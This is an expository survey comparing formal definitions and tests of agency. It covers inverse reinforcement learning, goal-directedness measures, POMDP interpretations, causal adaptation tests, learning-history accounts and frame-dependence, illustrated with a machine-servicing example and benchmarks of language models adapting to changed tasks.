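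A system can have a high MEG towards something it values only as a means. Suppose a mechanic cares only about next month's orders and can affect them only through the machine's condition. MacDermott and colleagues prove that the mechanic's MEG towards the machine's condition must then be at least as high as towards the orders. This helps an observer who can't wait a month, but a high score doesn't show what the mechanic ultimately wants.

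MacDermott and colleagues exclude the system's own actions from the variables that a goal may concern, which rules out the reward "do exactly what you do". Including the actions would give every deterministic policy the maximum score. For this reason, they say, measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it outputs would not be very informative. The interesting goals would concern the text's effects on something else, such as a user's opinions.

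### Internal states as beliefs

The tests so far attribute goals to a system and more or less take its beliefs about its surroundings for granted. Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, look for both goals and beliefs, and they do so by examining the system's internals. They assume that we know its internal states, how each input changes them, and which output goes with each state. Such a system is called a stochastic Moore machine.

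An interpretation then has three parts. The first is a POMDP, with hidden states, dynamics, observations and rewards. The second is a map ψ that turns every internal state m into a belief ψ(m), which is a probability distribution over the hidden states. The third is a pair of conditions:

1. When an input moves the system from m to m', the new belief ψ(m') must be what Bayes' rule gives, starting from ψ(m) and using the POMDP's dynamics and the input.
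2. The output in state m must be the optimal action for the belief ψ(m).

If both conditions hold, the system can be read as solving the POMDP, and Biehl and Virgo call the system together with the POMDP an agent. The rewards exist only in this interpretation, and the system never receives them.

One example uses a problem with a known solution from the operations researcher Edward Sondik. The system's internal state is a number between 0 and 1. The system gives one output if the number is below 0.1188 and the other if it is higher. From 0, one input moves the number to 0.25 and the other moves it to 0.67. Read as a belief, the number is the probability that the hidden state is the first of two. Someone who was certain of the second state and knew Sondik's transition and observation probabilities would get the same two numbers from Bayes' rule.

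The workshop's timer, which orders a service at every tenth step, also passes. Its internal state is a count from 0 to 9. The count can be read as the belief of someone who thinks that a service always leaves the machine working and otherwise expects it to behave like the neglected machine. At count 0, this person is certain that the machine works. The probability then falls with every step, reaching 0.36 at count 9. The timer receives no information about the machine, so the belief needs no other updates to satisfy Bayes' rule. If a working step is worth 1, a service costs 1.47 and the discount factor is 0.9, it is optimal to order a service at count 9 and no earlier.

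Most of this story is false. A service costs 0.3, not 1.47, and doesn't always leave the machine working. But Biehl and Virgo require beliefs and actions to be consistent with one another, not to match the real environment, and an agent can reason consistently from a wrong model. The timer would pass their test even if it were disconnected from the machine. MEG, by contrast, is zero wherever there is no influence.

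The test leaves out the true environment because otherwise nobody could have mistaken beliefs. This also makes it permissive, since the timer has no plasticity and needs no sensors, yet counts as having a probability for the machine's condition and a reason for every service. The test is very strict, however, in requiring beliefs to follow Bayes' rule exactly. A person who updates approximately, as presumably everyone does, would fail it for a POMDP that describes their thinking quite well. Biehl and Virgo present their definition as one example of what an answer could look like, and don't claim that all agents are rational or have beliefs and goals.

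### What outward behaviour alone can show

In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024) suppose that an observer knows the probability of each response a system could give to every possible sequence of inputs, but knows nothing about its insides. The observer attributes to the system a "teleo-environment", an imagined environment that also produces a success signal the system can't see. The imagined environment represents the system's beliefs, and the success signal represents its goal. The system counts as rational if its policy maximises the probability that success occurs at least once.

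Their main result is that a policy is the only optimal one for some teleo-environment exactly when it is deterministic. As in an MDP, a policy that randomises can't beat the best of the policies it mixes, so it is never the only optimal one. Conversely, any deterministic policy is the only optimal one in a world where success comes with probability 1/2 at every step as long as all actions so far have followed the policy, but can never come after a single departure. Following the policy leads to success eventually with certainty, while any departure leaves some chance of never succeeding.

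For any deterministic policy, there is a goal that explains it perfectly. McGregor and colleagues describe this as "in a sense a 'no-go theorem'" for tests meant to recognise agents by their behaviour. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025), the mathematical companion to that paper, says that this work calls into question whether agents can be distinguished from non-agents in the way Orseau and colleagues attempt.

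That conclusion goes further than the theorem. The goal the theorem supplies just restates the policy, like a reward for doing exactly what one does, and takes as long to state. Orseau and colleagues' comparison would penalise such a goal for its length or leave it off the list of goals, as their list of four balloons did. The theorem does show that being optimal for some goal is no evidence of agency, so any test for agency has to rely on restricting which goals count. McGregor and colleagues list as a limitation that they have no way to say which attributions are more natural or useful.

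The theorem also depends on allowing every policy. Suppose a mechanic can neither see the machine nor remember anything, and succeeds only by leaving it alone at the first step and servicing it at the second. Always taking the same action fails. The mechanic must service the machine with the same probability p at both steps, so the chance of success is (1 − p)p, which is highest at p = 1/2. Tossing a coin can therefore be the only optimal policy for a chooser without memory. McGregor and colleagues make the same point with a standard puzzle about an absent-minded driver, and suspect that limits of this kind might help identify the natural attributions.

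McGregor and colleagues also show that the beliefs and goals an observer attributes to a system depend on each other. Suppose that with probability 0.9 a system succeeds at the first step and enters situation X, where action A would bring a second success. Otherwise it fails and enters situation Y, where it needs action B to succeed. The system can't tell X from Y. A second success is worth nothing, so it should choose B. An observer could say that the system is certain it is in Y, although X is nine times as likely, or that it correctly thinks X more likely but has nothing left to gain there. They prove that both kinds of description can be used at every later step. In the first, the system updates its beliefs as if it had learned that it hasn't succeeded yet. In the second, it updates them by the ordinary Bayes' rule, and its goal counts only the first success.

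A mechanic who services a working machine may think that it is broken, or may know that it works and enjoy the job. The mechanic's behaviour fits both explanations unless we assume something about either the mechanic's beliefs or desires.

### What each test needs to know

| Test | What the observer must supply | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Inverse reinforcement learning (Ng and Russell) | The policy or recorded actions, the environment, and the assumption that the actions are optimal | A set of rewards |
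| Device or agent (Orseau and colleagues) | A record of inputs and outputs, a model of the environment, and prior weights for devices and goals | A probability of being an agent |
| MEG (MacDermott and colleagues) | The policy or its trajectories, the ability to run other policies in the environment, and a goal or a list of variables it may concern | A score from zero upwards |
| POMDP interpretation (Biehl and Virgo) | All internal states, how inputs change them, and the outputs | Whether a proposed POMDP fits |
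| Teleo-environments (McGregor and colleagues) | The response to every possible sequence of inputs | All goals and beliefs that fit |

The first three tests require a model of the environment or access to it, so they are useful for a simulated robot, whose environment a researcher can copy and rerun. But they may give the wrong result for a system with false beliefs. If a mechanic services working machines in the mistaken belief that they are broken, a researcher who calculates from the true state will conclude that the mechanic is incompetent or likes servicing machines. The last two tests allow for false beliefs, but leave far more interpretations open.

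They also require different kinds of access to the system. Someone with only a log could attempt the device comparison. No log contains the system's response to every possible sequence of inputs, although a researcher with a copy of a program can test as many sequences as time allows. Internal states are even harder to use, because in a large neural network they are lists of numbers whose meaning is mostly unknown. Searching for a map from those numbers to beliefs would be a research project in itself. MacDermott and colleagues hope to apply MEG to such networks by looking for utility functions that take the hidden states as input.

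Inspecting a system's internal states doesn't necessarily show whether it plans or only reacts. Suppose a switch stores the latest reading of a machine's condition, "works" or "broken", and orders a service whenever the reading is "broken". We can interpret the stored reading as a belief, held with certainty, about the machine's condition. If the readings are accurate, this belief changes as Bayes' rule requires. With the real costs and a discount factor of 0.9, the switch always outputs the optimal action. By Biehl and Virgo's definition, the switch together with the machine's table of probabilities and rewards is an agent.

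## Whether the policy would change if its effects changed

The switch that orders a service whenever its latest reading is "broken" would keep ordering services even if services no longer fixed the machine. The workshop would then earn an average of 0.133 per step, compared with 0.333 if it left the machine alone. A human mechanic would presumably notice and stop. Kenton and colleagues base their definition of agency on this difference, counting a system as an agent if it would adapt its policy when its actions affected the world differently.

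A firm that sets its price to maximise profit meets this definition, because it would choose another price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. The rock that blocks a pipe by accident doesn't meet it. The system has to adapt only if it is aware of the change, so a mechanic who keeps servicing a machine because he hasn't found out that servicing it is useless can still be an agent.

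### A mouse on ice

The smallest example in the paper is a mouse in the middle of three squares in a row. It can go left or right, but the floor is icy, so it ends up on the side it chose with probability 0.75 and on the other side with probability 0.25. A piece of cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. The mouse's chances of finding the cheese are

going right: 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

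going left: 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.30

If somebody moves the cheese so that it is on the right with probability only 0.1, the two figures swap, and a mouse that knows about the change goes left. The figures also swap if the cheese stays where it was but the ice becomes so slippery that the mouse moves as intended only a quarter of the time. If both things change, going right is best again.

Kenton and colleagues use two kinds of variable to state the test exactly. Object-level variables describe what happens on one occasion: which way the mouse chooses to go, where it ends up and whether it gets the cheese. Each has a mechanism variable, which describes how it depends on the other object-level variables. The mechanism for the mouse's position is the 0.75 probability, the mechanism for getting the cheese is the 0.9 probability, and the mechanism for the choice is the mouse's decision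 rule. In an MDP, the states, actions and rewards are object-level variables, while the transition dynamics, the reward function and the policy are mechanisms.

An experimenter can change an object-level variable by picking up the mouse once and putting it on the left, or change a mechanism by making the ice more slippery for a long series of trials. The long series gives the mouse a chance to find out and adjust, and the experimenter measures its decision rule after any learning has settled. This tests whether the transition dynamics affect the policy, whereas an MDP rules out the reverse effect, of the policy on the dynamics.

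### From experiments to agents

The discovery algorithm tests every ordered pair of variables by changing the first, holding all variables outside the pair fixed, and checking whether the probabilities of the second change. The mouse example has six variables, so there are thirty ordered pairs. The experiments show that the mouse's decision rule changes with the slipperiness of the ice and the location of the cheese, but that moving the cheese doesn't affect how slippery the ice is.

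To separate ends from means, the algorithm repeats some of the experiments with connections cut. If the mouse's position no longer affects its chance of getting the cheese, the mouse has no reason to respond to the ice, so its position was only a means. Nothing in the model depends on getting the cheese, so there is no outgoing connection to cut, and the mouse still responds to where the cheese is likely to be. That response disappears only when the mouse's choice stops affecting its position. The algorithm therefore labels the choice as a decision and getting the cheese as its goal.

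This test could show whether a system values something only as a means, which can't be determined from a high MEG alone. Suppose next month's orders stopped depending on the machine, and the mechanic knew this. A mechanic who cared only about the orders would no longer care whether repairs succeed, but one who valued a working machine for itself would still respond to changes in the success rate.

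A system may fail to respond because the experimenter made too small a change. Suppose the experimenter lowers the success rate of repairs from 0.8 to 0.4. With a discount factor of 0.9, "service only when broken" is still the best policy, so even a perfect mechanic would carry on as before. Servicing working machines as well becomes worthwhile only when the rate falls below about 0.34, and giving up on repairs only when it falls below about 0.21.

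Kenton and colleagues prove that the algorithm finds the correct decisions and goals under five assumptions. These include that agents always respond optimally to a change and that the experimenter can set every mechanism at will. They also include that only decisions respond to mechanisms in the way described above. This comes close to assuming that the definition is correct, so the theorem can't be evidence for it. The algorithm also mistakes two agents with the same goal for one. It does this with a person and a robot that have the same utility, and would presumably do the same with Alice and Bob if they shared the cost of all services.

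### The policy and the process that made it

Suppose somebody replaces a room's heater with a cooler. The thermostat will still switch the device on when the room is cold, which makes the room colder. Its policy doesn't change when its effects do, so the thermostat isn't an agent by this definition. But its designers would have built a different thermostat if they had known about the change, so Kenton and colleagues say that the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent.

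Most policies learned by reinforcement learning are not agents under the criterion that an agent would change its policy if its actions had different effects. These policies are frozen after training, so they would change only if somebody retrained them in the new environment. The training process is an agent because it would produce a different policy there. The rule "service only when broken" is not an agent either, whether it is stored in a computer or written on a card, because it would stay the same if servicing had different effects.

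Including the creation process makes the test easy to pass. A hammer doesn't adapt to a new kind of nail, but toolmakers who knew about the nails would have made a different hammer, so the hammer passes if we count its makers as part of the system. As with the thermostat, people do all the adapting. In reinforcement learning, however, the program itself adapts. If we rerun Q-learning in a workshop where services are useless, it will learn to leave the machine alone without anyone telling it about the change.

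### Frozen networks that adapt

A system can also adapt to the effects of its actions while its rule stays the same. Suppose a mechanic services a broken machine unless the last four services all failed. If services stop working, so that each fails with probability 0.9, four in a row will all fail with probability 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66, and the mechanic will probably give up soon. While services do work, each fails with probability 0.2, so four in a row will all fail with probability only 0.2⁴ = 1/625. If that happens, the mechanic will wrongly give up, and would have to try again occasionally to discover the mistake.

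A neural network with frozen parameters can also adjust its behavior. *Beyond Linear Attention* (2026) points out that any such adjustment has to come from how the network processes new material in its context. Researchers call this in-context reinforcement learning if the material includes rewards.

Liang and Lai (2026), in *Transformers Provably Implement In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Policy Improvement*, worked out how a network can do this with SARSA, a close relative of Q-learning. SARSA estimates the value of an action as w · φ(s,a), where φ(s,a) is a list of numbers describing the state and action, and w is a list of adjustable weights. After n recorded steps, it changes the weights to

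w + (α/n) Σ [ r + γ w · φ(s',a') − w · φ(s,a) ] φ(s,a)

where α is the step size, r is the reward and (s',a') are the next state and action. Liang and Lai give exact parameters with which one layer of a simplified transformer, the type of network behind language models, computes this formula from a record of the steps and the old weights. They also trained such a layer to imitate SARSA's updates on 5,000 random MDPs, each with nine states and four actions. They then tested it with its parameters frozen on 100 new MDPs, where it improved the policies almost exactly as SARSA did.

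In this system, the weights w do what the table of values does in a Q-learning program, and the frozen network does what the program's code does. Nobody would call a Q-learning program frozen because its code stays the same. Kenton and colleagues say only that learned policies "in general" aren't agents, because such policies won't adapt after training. That reason doesn't apply here.

For language models, the evidence is mixed. In *When Successful Strategies Fail*, Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) took tasks that involve typing commands into a computer and changed something that a successful solution had relied on, for instance by making a folder read-only. The instructions and the test for success stayed the same. The known solution no longer worked, so a model that solved a changed task had usually adapted in some way. On one set of 140 tasks, GPT-5.5's success rate fell from 97.0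 to 74.5 per cent, and the open model GPT-OSS-120B's fell from 78.6 to 29.4 per cent. The 74.5 per cent may overstate GPT-5.5's ability to adapt, because the researchers kept only changed tasks that GPT-5.5 had solved at least once.

Telling the models about the change recovered a substantial part of the loss. The models had often seen evidence of the change but failed to work out what it meant. This matters for the definition, because a system that hasn't understood what changed isn't yet aware of it. *STT-Arena* (2026) describes a cruder failure, in which language models keep to their old plan after the environment has changed. One model kept retrying a blocked route, much as the switch would keep ordering useless services.

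In *AdaExploreBench*, Wang, Lai and colleagues (2026) gave language models a series of cases and four possible actions. A hidden rule determined which action was best. Partway through, and without warning, the researchers replaced one factor in the rule and reversed the effect of another. On a scale where random choice scores 0 and perfect choice scores 100, Gemini-3.8-Flash scored 67, GPT-6 Sol 62 and the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B 8. Leaving the rule unchanged raised scores by only 6.2 points on average, and hardly at all for GPT-6 Sol, so discovering any rule was much of the difficulty. When tested on whether they could identify what had changed, the same three models scored 64, 48 and 6 per cent. Systems can adapt in this way to different degrees, but the definition allows only a yes-or-no answer.

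A model may adapt to a record of its past attempts without learning from their effects. *Imitation Dominates Reinforcement* (2026) studies models that receive their earlier attempts and rewards as plain text, and argues that this is closer to learning from examples than to reinforcement learning. In the workshop, if the context contains fifty useless services, a model that learns from the rewards will stop ordering them, while a model that imitates the record will order another.

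*Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) builds on Kenton and colleagues' definition and describes a language model's adaptation as "contextual". This seems right, and it implies that the adaptation lasts only as long as the context. A model that learns not to write to a read-only folder will have to learn this again in the next conversation unless somebody saves a note about it.

### Learning from consequences

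Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, holds that a frozen policy can be an agent, because agency depends on how the system came to behave as it does. He starts from the philosopher Fred Dretske's theory that a system acts only if it has learned to. The system must have learned to produce an output when it is in a certain internal state, partly because that state correlates with some feature of the environment. A bird that learns to peck at red pellets meets these conditions. A thermostat doesn't, because its designers built in the connection between temperature and heating.

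Dennett objected that evolution or design should do as well as learning. Butlin answers that thermostats would then count as agents, as would the scarlet gilia, a plant whose flowers change colour at the height of summer. This won't persuade Dennett, who willingly attributes beliefs and desires to a thermostat. Butlin also suggests that an agent should be somewhat independent of what its designers knew, but admits that a full defence would need more.

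Butlin's own objection is that Dretske's conditions are too easy to meet. AlexNet, a neural network from 2012, sorts images into 1,000 categories. In supervised training, it assigns a probability to each category for a given image, and an algorithm compares these probabilities with the correct label and adjusts the network. AlexNet develops internal patterns that correlate with pandas, for example, and learns to answer "panda" because of that correlation, so it meets Dretske's conditions. But Butlin thinks it has no goal. Having a function doesn't make it an agent, since a heart also has a function and isn't one.

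He contrasts AlexNet with DQN, a network from 2015 that learned to play Atari video games by Q-learning. DQN sees the screen and the score, but nobody tells it the correct move. A move that scores nothing may still be necessary to reach a position where points are available. Q-learning can discover this because it adjusts its estimate for an action in proportion to the error

r + γ Q(s',a') − Q(s,a)

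where a' is the action that looks best in the next state. Suppose a program in the workshop has learned that a working machine is worth 1, and all its other estimates are still 0. It services a broken machine and the repair succeeds. The immediate reward is −0.3, but the error is −0.3 + 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.6, so the estimate for servicing a broken machine goes up.

Butlin's argument can be set out as follows:

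1. An agent produces outputs because they contribute to good performance over a whole episode of interaction.
2. A system does this only if it learned its behaviour through a process that uses information about how outputs affect later inputs.
3. Reinforcement learning uses this information. Supervised learning only compares each output with a correct answer.
4. Therefore, systems trained by reinforcement learning are agents, and systems trained by supervised learning are not.

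The second premise excludes more than image classifiers. A program that computes the best policy from a table supplied by a programmer doesn't learn, so Butlin doesn't count it as an agent. He also generally excludes programs that learn which arm of a gambling machine pays best, because pulling an arm doesn't change the situation the program faces next. This seems harsh, since such a program would switch arms if the payouts changed. Kenton and colleagues use almost the same example, and their algorithm identifies the choice of arm as a decision.

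The two accounts also disagree about programs that all follow "service only when broken":

| Where the rule came from | Would the program adapt by itself, as Kenton and colleagues require? | Is it an agent for Butlin? |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning that is still running | Yes | Yes |
| Q-learning, then frozen | No | Yes |
| Policy iteration on a supplied table | No | No |
| Supervised learning from the Q-learning program's actions | No | No |

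Butlin accepts that only one of the frozen program and its supervised copy is an agent, even though the two could contain exactly the same numbers. He also thinks that a "swampman", philosophers' imagined exact duplicate of a living person that forms by chance in a swamp, would not immediately be an agent. He considers looking for reasoning at the moment of action instead of a history of learning, but objects that neither AlexNet nor DQN does much reasoning of this kind, so this criterion would not distinguish them. This objection matters only to someone who already believes that AlexNet and DQN differ in agency.

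A program's history can explain why it follows its present rule. The frozen program services broken machines because servicing them led to higher rewards, whereas the copy does so because its training examples contained services. But this difference doesn't matter for predicting what the two programs will do next.

The two kinds of training are also not fully distinct. Liang and Lai trained their network by supervised learning, using SARSA's updates as the correct answers. But in a new MDP, the system learns from rewards and from how its actions change the state, as Butlin requires. He holds that reinforcement learners become agents gradually as they learn, so this system could presumably become an agent again in each new MDP.

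In 2022, Butlin concluded that language models trained only to predict the next word aren't agents, because their outputs in training never affect their later inputs. Whether a model trained by reinforcement learning on single answers is an agent depends on what counts as an action, each token or the whole answer. If the whole answer is one action, the problem is like the gambling machine. A model that learns over many rounds of calling tools and reading their results seems to be an agent under either definition of an action.

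### Looking ahead

Some reinforcement learning programs learn a model of the environment and use it to compare the results of possible actions before taking one. Butlin (2023) argues in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* that these programs can act for reasons, since they represent facts that count in favour of their actions.

Such a program can adapt quickly. Suppose the machine is broken and the program looks two steps ahead. As in Bellman's calculation, a service is then worth 0.5 and leaving the machine alone is worth 0.1. If the program changes one entry in its model, lowering the probability that a service succeeds from 0.8 to 0.1, a service is worth −0.3 + 0.1 = −0.2, and the program leaves the machine alone. DQN would have to experience failed services until its estimates fell. In Kenton and colleagues' terms, the program with a model adapts as soon as it is aware of the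 change, even if it has not experienced a failure.

Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, agrees with Butlin that an agent must learn its sensitivity to later benefits, but thinks that calculating the results of actions amounts only to goal-directed control. Philosophers usually require more for acting for reasons. On Dung's account, it is enough that a system can combine and revise its beliefs, reflect on its reasons, and endorse or reject them. Dung leaves open whether less would be enough. The two-step program clearly doesn't reflect on its reasons, but many animals may not either.

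### Learning that never stops

Freezing a policy makes sense if learning is a search for a solution. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, call this view of learning a dogma and trace it partly to the MDP, which always has an optimal policy for the learner to find. They propose treating learning as endless adaptation, but admit that it is unclear how to evaluate a learner without a best policy to compare it with.

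In the workshop, we can estimate how much reward a program loses by continuing to learn. A program that has learned "service only when broken" but still tries the other action on 5 per cent of steps averages a reward of 0.730 per step, compared with 0.740 if it always follows the rule. If services become useless and the program learns to order them only on those 5 per cent of steps, it averages 0.318, compared with 0.133 if it had stopped learning and kept the old rule. Ignoring the time it takes to relearn, continued learning gives more reward on average if services are useless more than about 5 per cent of the time.

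*A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2023) defines what it means never to stop learning relative to a basis, the set of behaviours among which an agent searches. A continual learner never settles on any member of that set. Suppose services keep failing and recovering over the years, and a program keeps changing how it chooses among them. If the basis is the four deterministic stationary policies, the program never settles on one, so it is a continual learner. If the basis also includes rules that map whole histories to actions, the program isn't a continual learner, because it has followed one of those rules from the start.

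The same ambiguity affects much simpler systems. The policy "service only when broken" changes its output whenever the machine breaks, but always gives the same output for the same state. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel and colleagues conclude that such a policy is adaptive if any change in output counts as adaptation, but not if only a change in the rule does. They cite a theorem from the 2023 paper that extends this to all policies.

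Kenton and colleagues count only responses to a change in what actions do, so a thermostat's response to the cold doesn't qualify. But they still need to specify what must change in response. If a policy is a rule that maps whole histories to actions, then the mechanic who gives up after four failures never changes policy, and perhaps no person ever does. The definition can count people as agents only if "policy" means something narrower, such as what a system currently does when the machine is broken. In that sense, a frozen language model that stops trying to write to a read-only folder has changed its policy too.

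## Whether agency belongs to the system or to the description

Whether a frozen language model adapts depends on what we count as its policy. Other tests for agency depend on where we draw the system's boundary or which goals we allow. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel and colleagues argue that every test requires choices like these, and that a system is an agent only relative to a reference frame, the set of choices we must make before we can say whether it is an agent.

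### Four conditions and the choices behind them

Their definition of agency comes from research on simple organisms and robots. In 2009, Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, in *Defining Agency*, compared existing definitions and found a common idea: an agent does something by itself, according to a goal or norm, in some environment. They turned this into three conditions. Abel and colleagues split the last one into having a goal and adapting to pursue it, which makes four:

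| Condition | What it requires | What somebody has to choose first |
|---|---|---|
| Individuality | A boundary separates the system from its surroundings | Where the boundary runs |
| Source of action | The system produces its own actions | The variables in the causal model |
| Normativity | Goals or norms regulate what the system does | A test for which goals are meaningful |
| Adaptivity | The system steers by its inputs in pursuit of its goals | Which changes in behaviour count |

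A bird is the source of its wingbeats, but a wall knocked down by a wrecking ball is not the source of its fall.

For the first two rows, Abel and colleagues rely on Jiang's results about moving the boundary and on Kenton and colleagues' remark that their algorithm finds agents relative to the variables in the model. For the third, they point out that we can find a goal for anything. A broken thermostat that always outputs 20 degrees could have the goal of setting the temperature to 20 degrees, and a rock could have the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. Since every behaviour fits some reward, we need a further principle to dismiss such goals. For the fourth, they quote Lotfi Zadeh's 1963 remark that every system is adaptive with respect to something, so the useful question is what it is adaptive to.

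A system is an agent only if it meets all four conditions. Whether it meets each one depends on a choice that the facts about the system don't determine. So whether it is an agent depends on these four choices, which together make up the frame.

Abel and colleagues call this argument purely philosophical. They don't define a frame mathematically or prove their main claim, though they think the field already has what it needs to do both. They also give no rule for choosing a frame.

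### A thermostat in two frames

A thermostat is their main example. Suppose we draw the boundary around the device and its temperature sensor, and then make the other three choices in two different ways:

| Choice | First frame | Second frame |
|---|---|---|
| Variables | Room temperature, switch, heater | The same, plus the owner's setting of the dial |
| Goal test | A goal counts if it helps to predict the system | A goal counts only if the system sets it |
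| Adaptation | Any change of output in response to an input | Only a change in the rule that links inputs to outputs |

In the first frame, the thermostat is an agent. It operates the switch, the goal of keeping the room at 20 degrees predicts when it will do so, and its output changes with the temperature. In the second frame, it is not an agent, because we can trace the heater's behaviour back to the owner, who also set the goal, and the rule never changes. An agent must pass all three tests, so changing only the adaptation test in the first frame would disqualify the thermostat. The three pairs of options give eight possible frames, and the thermostat is an agent in one.

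Moving the boundary can reverse the result again. If the system includes both the thermostat and its owner, it sets its own goal, and the owner can replace the rule, so the system passes the second frame's tests. This example casts doubt on the assumption that agency is purely a property of an individual, which Timaite and Castelle also contest in *Agents without Agency*.

Recent papers disagree about whether a thermostat is an agent, but not about how it works. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) calls a thermostat a "delegated system" and not an agent, because it compares the temperature with a set value without appraising what the difference means. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) notes that some accounts count sufficiently complex thermostats as agents, although most people would not. *Agency cannot be a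 purely quantum phenomenon* (2025) reserves the word "agent" for systems that deliberate using a model, but allows that other fields may need other concepts.

### The comparison with velocity

A passenger who walks forward at 1 metre per second in a train travelling at 30 metres per second is moving at 1 metre per second relative to the train and 31 relative to the ground. Both speeds are matters of fact, though the passenger has no speed independent of a frame of reference. Agency could likewise be relative to a frame and still be a matter of fact. Abel and colleagues call the choice of frame arbitrary, but the chosen frame determines whether a system is an agent, so anyone who accepts the first frame and denies that the thermostat is an agent is mistaken.

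The comparison is imperfect because physicists can convert a velocity from one frame to another by adding or subtracting, but nobody has a similar formula for agency.

Another difference is that all velocity frames use the same concept of velocity, whereas a new goal test changes what we mean by a goal. The word "tall" is a closer comparison. Someone 1.75 metres in height is tall for a jockey and short for a basketball player, but is 1.75 metres by either standard. Likewise, switching between the two frames doesn't change what the thermostat does at 18 degrees, or what it would do if somebody replaced the heater with a cooler. It changes whether this behaviour is enough for agency. The relativity in the last two conditions therefore seems to come mostly from the word "agent", and less from the system.

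A measurement can need a frame without its result changing from one frame to another. The speed of light in a vacuum, for example, has to be stated relative to a frame, but it is the same in every frame that moves at constant velocity. Abel and colleagues mainly claim that any measurement of agency needs a frame. In their four supporting claims, they say that the results change with the frame in "nearly all" cases, in "many" cases, or in some cases, so there may be systems that get the same answer in every frame.

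Whether a system is an agent can have the same answer in every frame, even if each condition for agency depends on the frame. For example, suppose a puppet is in a sealed box with a clockwork motor that pulls its strings. If we draw the boundary around the puppet, it responds to inputs, but the motor is the source of its movements. If we draw it around the box, the source is inside, but there are no inputs to respond to. Both conditions depend on the boundary, but we don't get an agent in either case. To infer that a system's agency depends on the frame, we need one frame in which it meets all four conditions and another in which it fails at least one. The thermostat has both, but Abel and colleagues don't show that every system does.

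### Verdicts that survive a change of frame

If we allow every possible frame, no system is an agent in all of them, because in some frames even people never adapt. This happens when adapting means changing the rule that maps whole histories to actions. A test that every system fails can't distinguish between systems, which is a reason to exclude it. For the same reason, we can exclude a goal test that every rock passes.

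Some verdicts look stable across the remaining frames. It is hard to think of a useful frame in which a grain of sand drifting in a current is an agent and a sponge larva isn't. *Agency in Humans and AI* (Chai and Railton, 2025) describes agency as a profile of seven capacities that come in degrees, including representation, planning and learning. A sponge larva scores low, but it can swim towards light, dodge threats and find a place to settle on a reef. A robot vacuum cleaner that learns a map of the room also scores low. Chai and Railton see little reason to deny either some claim to agency, and they contrast both with the grain of sand, even if it happens to move in a similar pattern.

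The mechanic with the unconnected button is another stable negative case. MacDermott and colleagues' measure is zero for every goal that concerns only the machine's condition, so we don't have to choose among those goals, but we still have to specify the boundary and the variables.

It is harder to find a system that counts as an agent in every frame. An ordinary mechanic, who would stop servicing the machine if servicing no longer worked, passes most of the tests in the two thermostat frames. But the workshop's owner may have set the goal of keeping the machine running, and then a strict reading of "the system sets its own goal" excludes the mechanic too. Most people would conclude that this reading is too strict, which suggests that we judge frames partly by whether they classify people correctly.

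Notes on a 2026 discussion of Abel and colleagues' work on plasticity describe adaptation and control as "intrinsic properties of agents". This seems to contradict frame-dependence. The two are compatible only if "intrinsic" means that adaptation and control have definite values once we fix the boundary and the set of environments.

### Choosing a frame by its predictions

Abel and colleagues mention one possible rule for choosing a frame, which is to formalise Dennett's intentional stance and prefer the frame that best predicts or explains the system.

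Suppose an observer has to predict what a mechanic will do at 100 steps when the machine is broken. Services work at 90 of these steps but are useless at the other 10, and the mechanic knows which are which. The rule "service only when broken" gives 90 correct predictions, while the goal of keeping the machine working at low cost gives 100. For the switch that orders a service whenever its reading is "broken", the rule gives 100 correct predictions and the goal gives 90. Predictive success therefore supports the view that the mechanic is an agent and the switch is not.

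If the observer had to predict only the 90 ordinary steps, however, the rule and the goal would work equally well for both systems. And somebody with a complete description of the mechanic's brain and unlimited computing time might not need goals at all. Which frame is more useful therefore depends on what the observer wants to predict, what they know, and how much effort they can put in.

These are still choices, but they are easier to defend than a bare preference for one frame. A workshop owner who is about to install a different kind of machine needs to know what the mechanic and the switch would do in new conditions, so the owner has a reason to include those conditions in the comparison. Once the owner has specified them, which description predicts better is a matter of fact.

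Some researchers don't accept this as an account of agency, however well it works. *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) objects that models built from an outside observer's viewpoint may vary with the level of agency the observer assumes, and looks instead for a mechanism inside the system that initiates its actions. *A Matter of Time* (2026) argues that if we ascribe agency wherever an observer can identify a preferred state, the concept no longer distinguishes anything.

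### Systems that draw their own boundary

In the late 1950s, the biologist David Rogers filmed a white blood cell chasing and engulfing a bacterium among red blood cells. Philip Ball opens a report for the John Templeton Foundation (2023) with this film. He writes that agency seems to be a real and general characteristic of living organisms, although biology has no widely accepted theory of it. According to Quanta Magazine's *Is Life Just Different?* (2026), some biologists regard agency as fundamental to all life, while others reject the term for every organism except humans.

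Barandiaran and colleagues offer a theory on which the white blood cell would be an agent whatever frame we use. They accept that we can group things as we like. For example, a table, a lamp and a computer make up a "workplace" only because this grouping is useful to us. But a cell separates itself from its surroundings whether or not anyone observes it, because its chemical reactions produce a membrane and the membrane keeps the reactions together. They add that some systems must be able to create their own boundaries, because if every boundary needed an observer, the observer's own boundary would need another observer, and so on without end.

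Their definition treats the system as a network of processes. Each process depends on at least one other in the network, enables at least one other, and would tend to run down in isolation. Because the system can fall apart, some things that happen to it are good or bad for its continuation, and this gives it norms that nobody else assigned. The system is an agent if it also changes the conditions of its interaction with the environment in ways that help maintain some of its processes.

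The phrase "changes the conditions" is meant to cover cases like diving. Someone who dives off a cliff and someone who falls off it follow almost the same path under gravity. But the diver used their muscles to start the fall, so they briefly changed the conditions of the interaction before the environment took over. A gliding bird does something similar with small movements of its wings.

Barandiaran and colleagues apply the three conditions to several cases:

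| Case | Is the system an individual? | Does it drive the interaction? | Does the interaction serve its own norms? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gas in a container | No | No | No |
| Person with a Parkinson's tremor | Yes | Yes | No |
| Kitten warmed by its mother | Yes | No | Yes |
| Bacterium swimming towards food | Yes | Yes | Yes |

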